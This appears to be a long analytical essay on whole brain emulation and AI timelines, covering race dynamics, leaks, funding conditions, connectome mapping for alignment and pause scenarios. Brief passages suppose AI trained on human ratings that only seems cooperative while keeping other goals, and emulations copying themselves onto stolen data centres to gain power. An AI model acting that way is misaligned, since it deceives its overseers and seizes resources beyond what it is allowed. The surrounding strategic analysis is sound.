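Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, explored this question by simulating 100,000 possible histories. Each used randomly drawn values for the level of detail required, a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion, the trend in computer prices, and the dates when scanning and neuroscience would be ready.

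| Last to arrive | Share of histories | Likely consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 56% | Plenty of warning, because emulations of smaller animals work first |
| Neuroscience | 35% | A sudden breakthrough, perhaps after a long period without visible progress |
| Scanning | 8% | Many emulations copied from a few brains |

The shares depend heavily on Sandberg's own guesses, as he says. When he used an older dataset of computer prices, neuroscience came last in 51 percent of the histories and computing power in only 32 percent.

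Eckersley and Sandberg think it is broadly safer for emulation to arrive sooner, because computers would be slower and the effects more gradual. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015* (2015) helps explain what might go wrong if the effects were sudden. Groups of emulations that feared one another would have reasons to attack first, and the attacks could escalate. Emulations could also turn wealth into power more directly than people can. A billionaire who wants to run a large organisation has to find and manage other people, but an emulation could copy itself, and the copies would share its aims. With a thousand times the resources, it might have a thousand times the capacity.

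Computer prices limit all of this. Sandberg measures the danger of a sudden change by how many emulations a million dollars could run on the day the technology first works. If computing power is the last requirement to be met, the money could run at most one. If scanning or neuroscience is last, computers may have become far more powerful than necessary by then, and in some of his scenarios the number is in the billions. He isn't sure how seriously to take those extremes.

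The 2026 estimate of $40,000 an hour puts the cost of running one human emulation at about $350 million a year, which is within the budgets Sandberg assumed. There would be the most warning if computing power were the last required technology to arrive, but that is already unlikely if the estimate is roughly right. The change would still be fairly gradual if the other technologies were ready today, because a million dollars would buy only 25 hours of one emulation's time. If chips become a thousand times cheaper before the neuroscience is ready, the same money would buy nearly three years.

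Their weaker suggestion, that scanning should come before full understanding, is harder to combine with this. A project that already had many brains scanned when the neuroscience was ready could start by emulating many different people. This would presumably reduce the risk of one person with a dangerous character being copied a million times and dominating the rest. But scanning early also makes it more likely that neuroscience will be the last requirement met, and in Sandberg's model that is when breakthroughs come with little warning.

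Slow computers would also weaken the case for building emulations. Salamon hoped that a four-year lead would allow 4,000 subjective years of safety work, but at five times human speed it would allow only 20.

A more serious problem is that the argument for haste applies only to complete emulations. Slow, expensive computers would restrain anyone trying to run a whole human brain, but they would do little to restrain a company running one learning rule from the cortex on simple artificial neurons. Bringing emulation forward would require speeding up neuroscience, which would also give the company its learning rule sooner.

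### Openness and stolen computers

Eckersley and Sandberg also linked the danger to computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can keep control of their computers, but it is more likely to destabilise relations between countries if computing time is easy to steal. An emulation could fill a stolen data centre with copies of itself, whereas an ordinary thief has limited uses for one.

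Whether openness helps also depends on computer security. Publishing the technology seems to make it safer if the computers that run emulations can be kept secure, but may make it more dangerous if deep insecurity is unavoidable, since anyone who broke into enough machines could run what they had downloaded. Eckersley and Sandberg pointed to some arguments that good security is achievable, and tentatively favoured open scientific methods and free software.

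Openness could also help spread power. Eckersley, who was chief computer scientist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Open Philanthropy that developing AI privately in large companies could concentrate power in a small group. He thought more openness might reduce that risk, but that its disadvantages needed weighing too.

Another of his remarks in the same conversation gives a reason to doubt the security half of the argument. He said engineers could build computers that keep data encrypted at every level, but in practice nobody does because such machines are less convenient. Cloud servers usually decrypt data to process it, so an intruder on one might be able to read an emulation while it ran.

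A complete emulation would be slow to steal, because its synapses would take up about 3.5 petabytes and copying them over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection would take a month. A learning rule might be small enough to email. Security can therefore protect a complete emulation much better than the components that AI developers would want, and it can't protect any components the project has already published.

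### One large secret project

A project could try to avoid spillover by keeping everything secret until the emulation works. According to the 2026 essay, this is somewhat implausible, and the scale of the work supports that judgement. The project would need dozens of specialised electron microscopes, whose makers would know who had bought them. It would also need a very large staff to check the tracing of a human brain, even if software did nearly all the work.

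Suppose the project employs 500 people for ten years. Even if each has only a one in 10,000 chance per year of passing on something important, the chance that nobody does is

0.9999<sup>5,000</sup> ≈ 0.61.

That leaves a 39 percent chance of a leak, and the one in 10,000 figure is optimistic. People change jobs, and a neuroscientist who moves to a brain-inspired AI company can't forget which approaches worked. Some of the most valuable knowledge is about what failed, and someone can pass that on in seconds without writing anything down.

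Rivals can also benefit without learning any details. Anthropologists call this stimulus diffusion. Sequoyah, a Cherokee silversmith who couldn't read English, knew that English speakers could put their words on paper, and by 1821 he had invented a writing system for Cherokee. Similarly, if other laboratories heard a rumour that somebody had made a patch of simulated cortex learn like a real one, they would have reason to spend money on the problem.

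Secrecy has drawbacks even when it works. The project would lose outside critics, who might notice a fault in its tests. Armstrong and colleagues point out that although secrecy can reduce the pressure to cut corners, it can also interfere with the trust teams need to reach agreements. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing itself promotes secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks. A rival who suspects a secret project exists may also overestimate its progress.

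A secret project would be most plausible if the remaining work could be done quickly. If neuroscientists elsewhere had already discovered most of what an emulation needs, a small team might finish it in a year or two without leaking much.

### Withholding the dangerous parts

The project could instead publish most of its work and withhold only what would help AI developers, such as its update rules. Its staff could still attend conferences, and outsiders could check its scans. This would be much easier to maintain than complete secrecy.

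Withholding a dangerous result would delay rivals only until somebody else found the same thing, and Astera intends to publish whatever it finds. The project would also need to recognise the danger before anyone misused the result. Byrnes complains that AI safety researchers often publish an idea because safe AI would need it, without noticing that any powerful AI would need it too. Emulation researchers could easily make the same mistake, because an accurate update rule is essential to a faithful emulation and might be equally useful to a company with no interest in copying anybody.

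Withholding would be most useful near the end. If the project had only a few months of work left, even a short delay to its rivals could be enough to keep it ahead.

### Rules for everyone

Rules that applied to every developer would reduce the competitive disadvantage of being careful. Armstrong and colleagues suggest several ways to lower enmity between developers, including joint projects, common aims and shared technology. Sharing technology is awkward here because it also spreads the dangerous components. A merger looks better because it removes a competitor and lets the combined team share results internally.

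Whether developers would keep to an agreement depends partly on how much danger they see. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed. When the danger is low, they race. At intermediate levels, racing and holding back are both stable, so each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Faster progress on safety favours holding back, but even very fast safety progress doesn't rule out a race.

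*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives figures for a similar game. Two players who are always safe earn 59 points each. A player who is always unsafe earns 121.6 points against a safe one, unless disaster strikes first. Being unsafe against a safe player therefore earns more on average until the chance of disaster reaches about 51.5 percent. But if both players are already unsafe, neither gains by becoming safe alone until the chance reaches about 92.1 percent. Between those two percentages, each player does best by matching the other's choice, whether safe or unsafe.

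The exact percentages depend on the prizes in that game. But if the general pattern holds, an agreement would be easier to keep than to start once a race was under way. It would also have to include people who see little danger in their work. A company that sees its work as saving electricity may not believe it is in a dangerous race.

Checking compliance would be difficult too. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a 2026 review and model of such races, reports that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. Inspectors could count electron microscopes, but somebody could test a new learning rule on an ordinary computer. Byrnes thinks governments are very unlikely to regulate people who experiment with small models and publish the code.

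*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) is more hopeful, and argues that self-interest could lead countries to accept a moratorium on superintelligence. In its model, a country that loses the race but avoids catastrophe still gets something, so if coming second is only slightly worse than winning, the extra danger of racing may not be worth it. That reasoning might persuade governments, but it is less likely to persuade a start-up whose investors lose their money if it comes second.

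### What funders could require

Emulation is expensive, so funders have some power. They could require independent tests before a project moves from mice to monkeys, or a review before it publishes an update rule. A funder that supported two competing teams might reduce the enmity between them, because it would care less about which one won.

These conditions work only if the team can't get its money elsewhere. Bloomberg Law's *Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation* (2026) reports that Flourish raised funds from Bezos and investment firms including Lux Capital, where Reardon is a venture partner. If one investor had demanded years of extra testing, another could probably have taken its place. Astera pays for its own research and describes its AI teams as free from any need to raise funds or make a profit. That removes a reason to rush, but it also means outside funders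 can't influence Astera by threatening to withhold money.

Funders would also need good judgement about which work is dangerous. The 2026 essay argues that grantmakers have a poor record here, because they paid for AI safety research that made AI more capable without making it safe. Strict conditions on a careful project could backfire if they slowed it while less careful rivals continued as before.

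### Do leaks matter if AI companies are advancing anyway?

One reader of the essay argued that leaks from emulation research mostly don't matter. If governments ban AI research, companies can't use what leaks. If governments don't, companies will build superintelligence without the leaks, since they are having no trouble making AI more capable.

The author replied that a ban wouldn't be perfect. Research that needs only ideas and a few computers is hard to detect, so a new learning algorithm taken from the brain could help people get around the ban. The author also thought the reader's argument undercut the reason for building an emulation, which is supposed to have some decisive ability that AI companies lack.

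A careful project could lose its lead if its unfinished work leaks. Suppose an emulated person would be ready in 2045, and AI companies wouldn't match that person's most useful ability on their own until 2050. The emulation has a five-year head start. But its builders must have had the ability running in some form before they finished, say in 2041. If it leaks at once and the companies can use it, they get it nine years early, four years before the emulated person is ready.

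Now suppose the companies would have matched the ability by 2042 without help. A leak in 2041 brings that forward by only one year, so the reader is right that the leak hardly matters, but the emulation arrives three years too late.

Real leaks may be less useful than this, because a company might need years to turn a piece of simulated cortex into a product. A project with a short final stage could then stay ahead.

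The reader's position also becomes more consistent if an emulation's main advantage is that people could trust it. A leaked learning rule wouldn't make an AI company's systems more trustworthy, so the company could overtake the emulation in ability without replacing it. The emulated person might then check the work of stronger AI systems, although at $40,000 an hour they couldn't check much of it.

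## Which brain research, if any, is worth speeding up?

Research that maps the circuits behind innate drives is the best candidate, because it would probably teach people more about giving AI good motives than about making AI more capable. The case for speeding up emulation as a whole is much weaker, because it mostly relies on emulation arriving before human-level AI, which looks very unlikely as of late 2026.

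### The case for speeding up nothing

The 2011 workshop advised against speeding up emulation, using time as the tiebreaker. In its report, the workshop called this advice a best guess so far and acknowledged that its method of gathering expert opinion had many shortcomings. Its estimates deserve the same caution. Two readers thought that even a 14 percent chance of a good outcome from de novo AI was much too hopeful.

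One of these readers asked whether the same argument meant that nobody should speed up de novo AI either. Someone from the Singularity Institute agreed that it did. The reader concluded that the advice still allowed speeding up particular parts of emulation research, if anyone could find parts that didn't help AI developers much.

The 2026 essay also opposes emulation projects, but not all neuroscience. It objects to work that noticeably weakens the "security-through-obscurity" that human brain algorithms now have, and welcomes work that might make people more intelligent. In his 2022 profile of emulation for 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Benjamin Hilton considers research on how to govern emulation potentially important, but is unsure whether speeding up the technology would be good overall.

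Eth would rather speed up technologies that act as safeguards, because few people work on them and each can have more effect. Eth thinks it is a mistake to concentrate on slowing risky research. Many people do such research and have an interest in continuing, so one more opponent makes little difference. If safety-minded researchers stay out, less careful ones will do the work, and calls for restraint may lead a whole field to dismiss safety concerns as alarmism.

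This objection applies more strongly to campaigning against neuroscience than to refusing to fund an emulation project, because a funder who turns down a grant application is unlikely to provoke a backlash. Emulation also has few funders, and *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that spending on it is probably in the low tens of millions of dollars a year, so one refusal could make a real difference.

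### Mapping the drives

Byrnes thinks the order in which neuroscientists come to understand the parts of the brain matters a great deal. If they work out how the cortex learns before they work out how the hypothalamus and brainstem produce innate drives, people will be able to build powerful learning systems without knowing how to make them compassionate. In 2023 he thought research was heading that way, because nearly all the best researchers with a talent for algorithms were studying the cortex, striatum and cerebellum. They paid much more attention to how a reward signal changes what the brain has learned than to how the brain calculates that signal.

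He argues that connectomes would help correct this imbalance. A map of the cortex mainly records what one animal has learned and reveals the learning procedure only indirectly, as would a list of a language model's connection strengths. Researchers have also published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex, so another map would probably add little. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of special-purpose circuits, and nobody has looked closely at most of them. The circuits that control hunger are an exception because they are relevant to obesity. A connectome would help researchers choose which cells to study, though it wouldn't show by itself which ones produce compassion.

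Marblestone and Payne, in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, turn this idea into a proposal for the US Congress. They want $150 million over five years to map the whole brains of five small mammals with contrasting social instincts:

| Animal | Reason for including it |
|---|---|
| Male mouse and female mouse | Standard laboratory animals |
| Prairie vole | Forms monogamous bonds |
| Tree shrew | Highly territorial, and closer to primates |
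| Naked mole-rat | Lives in unusually cooperative colonies |

A circuit that appears in all five brains is more likely to be a general feature of mammals than one found only in a mouse. Differences between the vole's circuits and the mouse's might help explain why voles form lasting pairs. The project would finish mapping the male mouse's brain in its second year and label its reward circuits in the third. In the fourth year, it would add the other three species and invite alignment researchers to a public event to search the maps for circuits that steer behaviour.

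Marblestone and Payne think this could improve on how companies now train language models, which relies heavily on people rating the models' answers. Such training shapes what a model does but may leave its underlying goals unchanged. They compare the result to a sociopath who has learned to seem cooperative. They hope brain maps will provide a "reference design" for artificial motives.

The proposal has some weaknesses as a safety measure. It would publish maps of whole brains, including the cortex, and the essay's author believes that publishing a connectome probably makes partial emulations significantly easier to build. Marblestone and Payne also count it as a benefit that the maps could guide the design of energy-efficient neuromorphic chips. The final year of their plan includes a workshop with defence and intelligence research agencies to plan "brain-inspired neuromorphic spin-offs".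 Flourish, the brain-inspired AI company, would presumably welcome such a dataset.

The budget is optimistic too. They expect a mouse connectome to cost closer to $30 million than the $1 billion people once projected, thanks to new microscopes, protein barcodes and better tracing software. Zanichelli and colleagues put a comprehensive mouse programme at $100 million to roughly $1 billion, though that would include more than one map. Payne leads E11 Bio, which develops the barcodes, and Marblestone co-founded the organisation that created E11 Bio, so they know the technology well but have an interest in its success. Byrnes isn't an independent supporter either, because he says he played some role in bringing about the proposal.

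It is also uncertain how much the circuits would help. Byrnes expects future AI to learn somewhat like brains do, with a reward signal that designers could copy or adapt from the hypothalamus. An AI built in another way might not be able to use such a signal. Byrnes also worries that human social drives may differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees, so studying five small mammals might not reveal the drives that matter most.

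Drives and learning overlap somewhat. A map that explained curiosity, for example, could help people build stronger AI. But most of the drives Byrnes wants to understand, such as those behind loneliness and sympathy, have no obvious use to a developer who only wants a better problem-solver. A project could reduce the remaining risk by publishing its maps of the hypothalamus and brainstem first and delaying the cortex, though this might make it harder to see how those regions work with the cortex.

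### Delay AI, or learn to align it?

When Byrnes discussed these questions with the essay's author in 2026, he agreed that an organisation trying to create complete human emulations would pass through dangerous partial ones. He also guessed that an emulation project announced without details would do more harm than good. But he wanted to judge each piece of research by what it reveals, and he counted certain connectome projects among the things he was most enthusiastic about.

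Byrnes suggested that he and the author differ over how much delay they would give up for progress on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue what people value. The author mostly wants to postpone powerful AI for as long as possible. Byrnes wants that too, but accepts a small risk of hastening AI for research likely to teach people something important about alignment. He thinks the weight given to delay should be "high but not infinite", since almost any published work on alignment carries some risk of helping AI developers.

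The author replied that AI safety researchers have made this trade before and got it wrong, and that funders couldn't tell which of them to believe. The author compared the funders to buyers at a used-car lot, who should shop elsewhere if they can't tell which car is good, even though there may well be a good one. Byrnes thought this was an overreaction, because people who judge by a poor record alone will never recognise a good argument.

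Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a mapping project raises the chance of solving alignment by 0.1 percentage points, and that each year of delay in AI raises the chance of a good outcome by 0.5 points. If the project is certain to bring AI forward by two years, the loss is one point, ten times the gain. If it has only a one percent chance of doing so, the expected loss is 0.01 points, a tenth of the gain. Byrnes and the author could therefore agree about the value of delay and still reach opposite conclusions if they estimated the chance of a harmful leak differently.

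They also disagree about whether research on drives could solve the problem. Byrnes divides the design of a learning AI into two questions: what to reward, and how to build something that gets better at earning rewards. Developers can build powerful AI without a good answer to the first, so it might go unanswered unless safety researchers answer it. The author suspects that research on drives is safe partly because it won't succeed. To know whether a mind will keep its values as it becomes more intelligent, researchers have to understand how intelligence works, and that knowledge is dangerous.

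Byrnes answered that parents don't need such a theory before they hand the world to their children. They try to raise people with good dispositions but can't control what those people decide. The author replied that children have human values because they are human, but nothing guarantees that a newly designed mind will have them. If the author is right, a map of the hypothalamus would be useful but far from sufficient.

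Their expectations about when AGI will arrive also matter. The author thinks AGI is more likely than not to be over 20 years away, and that treaties, professional norms and social stigma could delay it significantly. Byrnes puts the chance of that long a wait somewhat below half, and doubts that anyone can stop basic research. He points out that basic research that might lead to cheaper uranium enrichment is still legal.

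Byrnes's favourite project, mapping the human connectome, is slow, though. In 2023 he wrote that it was "not crazy to hope" for a complete map in the 2030s. A software engineer at a Princeton connectomics laboratory replied that expecting even a mouse connectome within about a decade was somewhat optimistic. By 2026 Byrnes was suggesting 2040 for a basic human connectome, or 2050 or later if money was short, followed by years of analysis. He argues that this is a reason to start early, since later researchers will need the data too. But if powerful AI arrives in the next few years, even a successful project will finish too late to affect how people build that AI.

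### Probes that favour complete emulations

Eth's preferred safeguard is the nanoscale neural probe, which doesn't yet exist. Large numbers of these probes would sit inside a living brain and measure what happens within and around individual synapses, which no existing tool can do.

The argument is that complete emulation needs these probes more than neuromorphic AI does. Much of the brain's processing happens inside cells, and neurons communicate using about ten common neurotransmitters and 200 less common chemicals that adjust their activity. An emulation has to reproduce whichever of these details matter, while neuromorphic AI developers can work around gaps in their knowledge. Probes should therefore help emulation catch up with neuromorphic AI.

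They would also help neuromorphic AI catch up with de novo AI, which Eth would like to avoid. He replies that emulation and neuromorphic AI will probably arrive close together because they need similar knowledge, while de novo AI may arrive at a very different time. A small speedup is therefore more likely to change whether emulation arrives before neuromorphic AI than whether neuromorphic AI arrives before de novo AI.

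This works only if de novo AI is slow. Suppose neuromorphic AI should arrive two years before emulation, and probes would remove that gap. Suppose they would also bring neuromorphic AI forward by two years relative to de novo AI. Each gap is uncertain, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten years, and for simplicity the two gaps are independent. The chance that neuromorphic AI arrives before both of the others is then:

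| When de novo AI should arrive, before any probes | Without probes | With probes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years after neuromorphic AI | 57% | 49% |
| 20 years before neuromorphic AI | 1.3% | 1.8% |

In the first case, probes mostly help emulation overtake neuromorphic AI, as Eth hopes. In the second, de novo AI is the main competitor, so probes make neuromorphic AI slightly more likely to come first. AI progress since 2017 has made the second case much more realistic.

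Probes that can show synapses changing in a living brain would also be very good tools for discovering update rules, which are what a company looking for the brain's learning algorithm would most want. Eth wrote before companies such as Flourish were raising large sums to look for that algorithm, but his distinction between the details of neurons and general principles offers little protection when one of those details is how neurons learn.

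### Emulations that can't learn

A project could leave out update rules and aim for a frozen emulation. This would be safer because the emulation couldn't drift by learning the wrong lessons, and the project would have no learning rule for anyone to take. Research on forward dynamics would probably also reveal less that is new.

The essay allows that such an emulation might be useful and fairly easy to make, which would weaken its conclusion. But if the emulation were only about as useful as a language model, as the essay predicts, it would be a very expensive substitute for one.

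A frozen emulation might still be valuable as a record of somebody's values. One reader of Byrnes's 2023 article suggested that an AI could study an emulation to infer what people want, even if the emulation ran too slowly to do useful work. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* doubts that this would add much. Language models have already learned a great deal about human values from human writing, and researchers can interview living people without destroying their brains. People would especially like to know what someone would value after years of careful reflection, but a frozen emulation couldn't show this because it can't learn.

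### Would it help to have emulation first?

Speeding up complete emulation might not make the world safer, even if someone could do it without speeding up anything else. Bostrom raises this doubt in chapter 14 of his book *Superintelligence*, summarised in *Superintelligence 27*, a post for an online reading group. He considers three possible benefits of emulation: people understand how human minds perform, emulations would inherit human values, and the change to a world with human-level AI might be slower.

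Bostrom finds problems with each. Nobody knows how a modified emulation would behave, while engineers can design an AI to be understandable. Copying human values may take a more accurate emulation than copying useful skills does, and people often aren't very nice anyway. A slower change would allow more time to respond, but it would also make competition among several powerful groups more likely, which he considers bad.

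Bostrom sees reasons why the second transition, from emulation to de novo AI, might be less dangerous than if AI came first. Emulated people would already be fast and numerous, so the AI would be less far ahead of them and easier to control. The group that developed emulation might also have a long enough lead to build AI without much competition. He concludes that emulation would probably reduce the risk from the first transition, but that the total risk of the two is unclear.

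Eth is more confident that emulated people would handle the second transition well. He cites Hanson's predictions that typical emulations would be smarter, more patient and less prone to mistakes than people today, and perhaps better at coordinating. They could also help AI learn human values by giving it far more feedback than biological people can. But Hanson also predicts a fiercely competitive economy, and Eth concedes that firms in it might treat safety precautions as a luxury.

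A reader of the 2011 workshop's report gave a different reason to develop emulation first. The reader argued that safe AI is much harder to build than unsafe AI, so a careful group would need a large advantage to finish first. In a race to build emulations, careful and careless groups would face the same task, so the careful group would need only a small advantage and could take its time after winning. Another reader thought that a careful group was unlikely to command more resources than every other AI project combined, and that whoever won might rush ahead out of stupidity.

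The dispute comes down to multiplying probabilities. Let *d* be the chance that people come safely through the arrival of de novo AI without help from emulations, and *d*′ the chance with their help. Let *w* be the chance of coming safely through the arrival of emulation. Emulation first is safer if

*w* × *d*′ > *d*.

If *d* is 0.5 and *w* is 0.9, *d*′ has to be above 0.56 for the emulation route to be more likely to go well than the direct route. If Eth is right and *d*′ is 0.7, the emulation route has a 63 percent chance of going well, compared with 50 percent for the direct route.

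But that 63 percent chance applies only if emulation comes first, and a project to speed it up may not achieve that. Suppose half of such attempts lead to neuromorphic AI instead, with only a 30 percent chance of a good outcome. The overall chance of a good outcome is then 0.5 × 0.63 + 0.5 × 0.3, or about 47 percent, which is worse than not trying. Eth therefore supports speeding up emulation only if doing so doesn't help neuromorphic AI to come first.

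His reply to Bostrom also depends on fast emulations. At about five times human speed, emulated people would have much less to offer.

### If AI comes first anyway

Bostrom thought promoting emulation made more sense if emulation and AI were likely to arrive at about the same time, which no longer seems likely. In Schons's optimistic estimate, the first convincing mouse emulation arrives in the 2030s and costs about $1 billion, and a human one arrives by the late 2040s and costs tens of billions. He says the human date could be off by 20 to 50 years. He also doubts that AI will speed everything up, because much of the work involves handling tissue and waiting for chemical processes.

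*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* predicts AGI within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10. It adds that Schons seems to be describing a frozen, generic brain, so emulating a particular person, with the ability to learn, would presumably take even longer.

By late 2026, some forecasters thought even 5 years was too long an estimate. In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), every forecaster thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed it down. Forecasts like this have been wrong before, but even if this one is ten years too early, emulation would still arrive well after such AI.

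Very capable AI would then speed up emulation, but probably not to a few weeks. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, these steps would remain:

| Step | Time needed | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Find the update rules | 3–12 months | Each batch of laboratory-grown neurons takes 1–3 months to mature |
| Check the method on mice | 2–4 months | Every failure means another scan and another test |
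| Scan a human brain | 2–4 months | Technicians have to prepare, expand and image the tissue |

These add up to between 7 and 20 months if nothing overlaps. The memo gives a very optimistic total of about six months, with roughly $10 billion of equipment, and a more realistic one of over a year. A cautious team might also want to test the method on monkeys, since nobody can scan the same human brain twice.

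By the time an emulated person was ready, AI might have improved for another year or more. That delay makes emulation a poor way to influence the first arrival of powerful AI, but it doesn't undermine other reasons for wanting emulation. One participant in the 2026 discussion mainly hopes emulation will revive people whose brains have been preserved, and expects that to happen after the most dangerous AI transitions, if humanity survives them.

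If AI is going to arrive first, emulation research might also do little harm. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that $100 million spent on it would bring AI forward by about a day. It assumes that neuroscience accounts for 3 percent of AI progress, and that $100 million is about 7 percent of a year's spending on the relevant kinds of neuroscience. The effect is therefore

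0.03 × 0.07 × 365 ≈ 0.8 days.

The estimate doesn't depend on the length of time until AGI, because a longer wait gives neuroscience more time to contribute but makes the $100 million a smaller share of total spending. It ranges from 0.2 days under less generous assumptions to 4 days under more generous ones.

The 3 percent figure is based partly on the history of AI. According to the memo, neuroscience contributed a lot to the original idea of neural networks and to the convolutional networks of 1989, which process images, but had no meaningful influence on most of the advances behind today's language models.

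An average can hide a small chance of something much worse. If the research had a one in a thousand chance of bringing AI forward by three years, and otherwise had no effect, the expected acceleration would also be about a day. The essay warns of this sort of breakthrough and argues that a project aimed at emulation is much more likely to produce one than ordinary neuroscience. The memo considers breakthroughs but spreads the credit for them evenly over every dollar of relevant neuroscience. The resulting estimate seems reasonable for microscopes but too low for research on how cortical neurons learn.

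### Racing against the end of a pause

Emulation would have more time to matter if governments paused AI development. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* uses a simple model to estimate how much early funding would help in that case. It assumes that the pause begins once AI can do most of the research, that building an emulation then takes 12 months, and that $100 million spent beforehand would save 0.3 months.

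Let *h* be the chance per month that the pause collapses, which stays the same throughout. The chance that the pause survives for *T* months is *e*<sup>−*hT*</sup>, where *e* is about 2.718. Saving a short time Δ helps only if the pause collapses during that last stretch, so the gain is roughly

*h*Δ*e*<sup>−*hT*</sup>.

The gain is largest when *h* = 1/*T*, meaning that the pause is expected to last as long as the emulation takes to build. It is then Δ/(*eT*), or 0.3/(2.718 × 12), which is about 0.9 percent.

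| Expected length of the pause | Chance of finishing in time without early funding | With early funding | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.2 |
| 12 months | 36.8% | 37.7% | 0.9 |
| 5 years | 81.9% | 82.3% | 0.4 |

Early funding does little for a very short pause, which will almost certainly end too soon, or for a very long one, which will probably last anyway. The memo settles on a typical gain of 0.3 percent. It then gives a 1 percent chance that emulations would be useful and the world would agree on a pause, and supposes that finishing in time would cut the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. Together these make

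0.003 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.000003,

or a reduction of three in a million for $100 million. By the same method, $10 million looks like better value per dollar and might be worth spending, while $1 billion looks much worse.

The result depends most on the guess that early work would save 0.3 months. If it saved three months instead, the gain with a 12-month pause would be about 10 percentage points. The memo calls this unlikely because capable AI would quickly redo most of what people had done before it. That is plausible for software and analysis, but less clearly right for things that take time to grow or build, such as a large collection of mature neurons or a microscope factory. However, AI could arrange for many of those to proceed at once.

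### If AI is slowed down

In 2026, leaders of AI companies proposed slowing AI, but mostly not in a way that fits this model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger AI model helps build the next one, and opposed a general pause. An emulation needs 12 months, or four to six such waits. Later that month, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported. These limits could last longer, and would leave people with AI good enough to help build an emulation.

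If a pause began before AI could do most of the neuroscience, building an emulation might take 20 years instead of one. A pause that was expected to last 10 years, with a constant risk of collapse, would have about a 14 percent chance of lasting 20. Shortening the work by two years would raise the chance that the pause lasted long enough to about 17 percent. Early funding could therefore be worth more than the memo suggests, but emulation would still probably arrive too late.

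One reader of the 2026 essay argued that emulation would be the safest thing to fund once governments had banned AGI research. Emulation is attractive because ordinary scientists can check its progress by testing whether an emulated mouse behaves like the original. Attempts to make humans more intelligent through genetics take years to check because the children have to grow up first, and nobody has an equally good test of whether a superintelligent AI is aligned.

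The essay's author replied that "WBE research is AGI research", so an emulation project could undermine the ban while obeying it. This objection applies much more strongly to research on update rules, which could give people a new learning algorithm to use in secret, than to maps of the hypothalamus.

Byrnes adds that a pause aimed at language models could help developers of more dangerous alternatives. These developers can tell campaigners that they dislike language models too, and present their own work as more controllable or easier to understand. He thinks most of them sincerely believe this, and compares them to environmentalists who harm the environment by opposing nuclear power. A regulator deciding which brain research to exempt from a pause would therefore learn little from the researchers' intentions, and would have to consider what others could build with the results.
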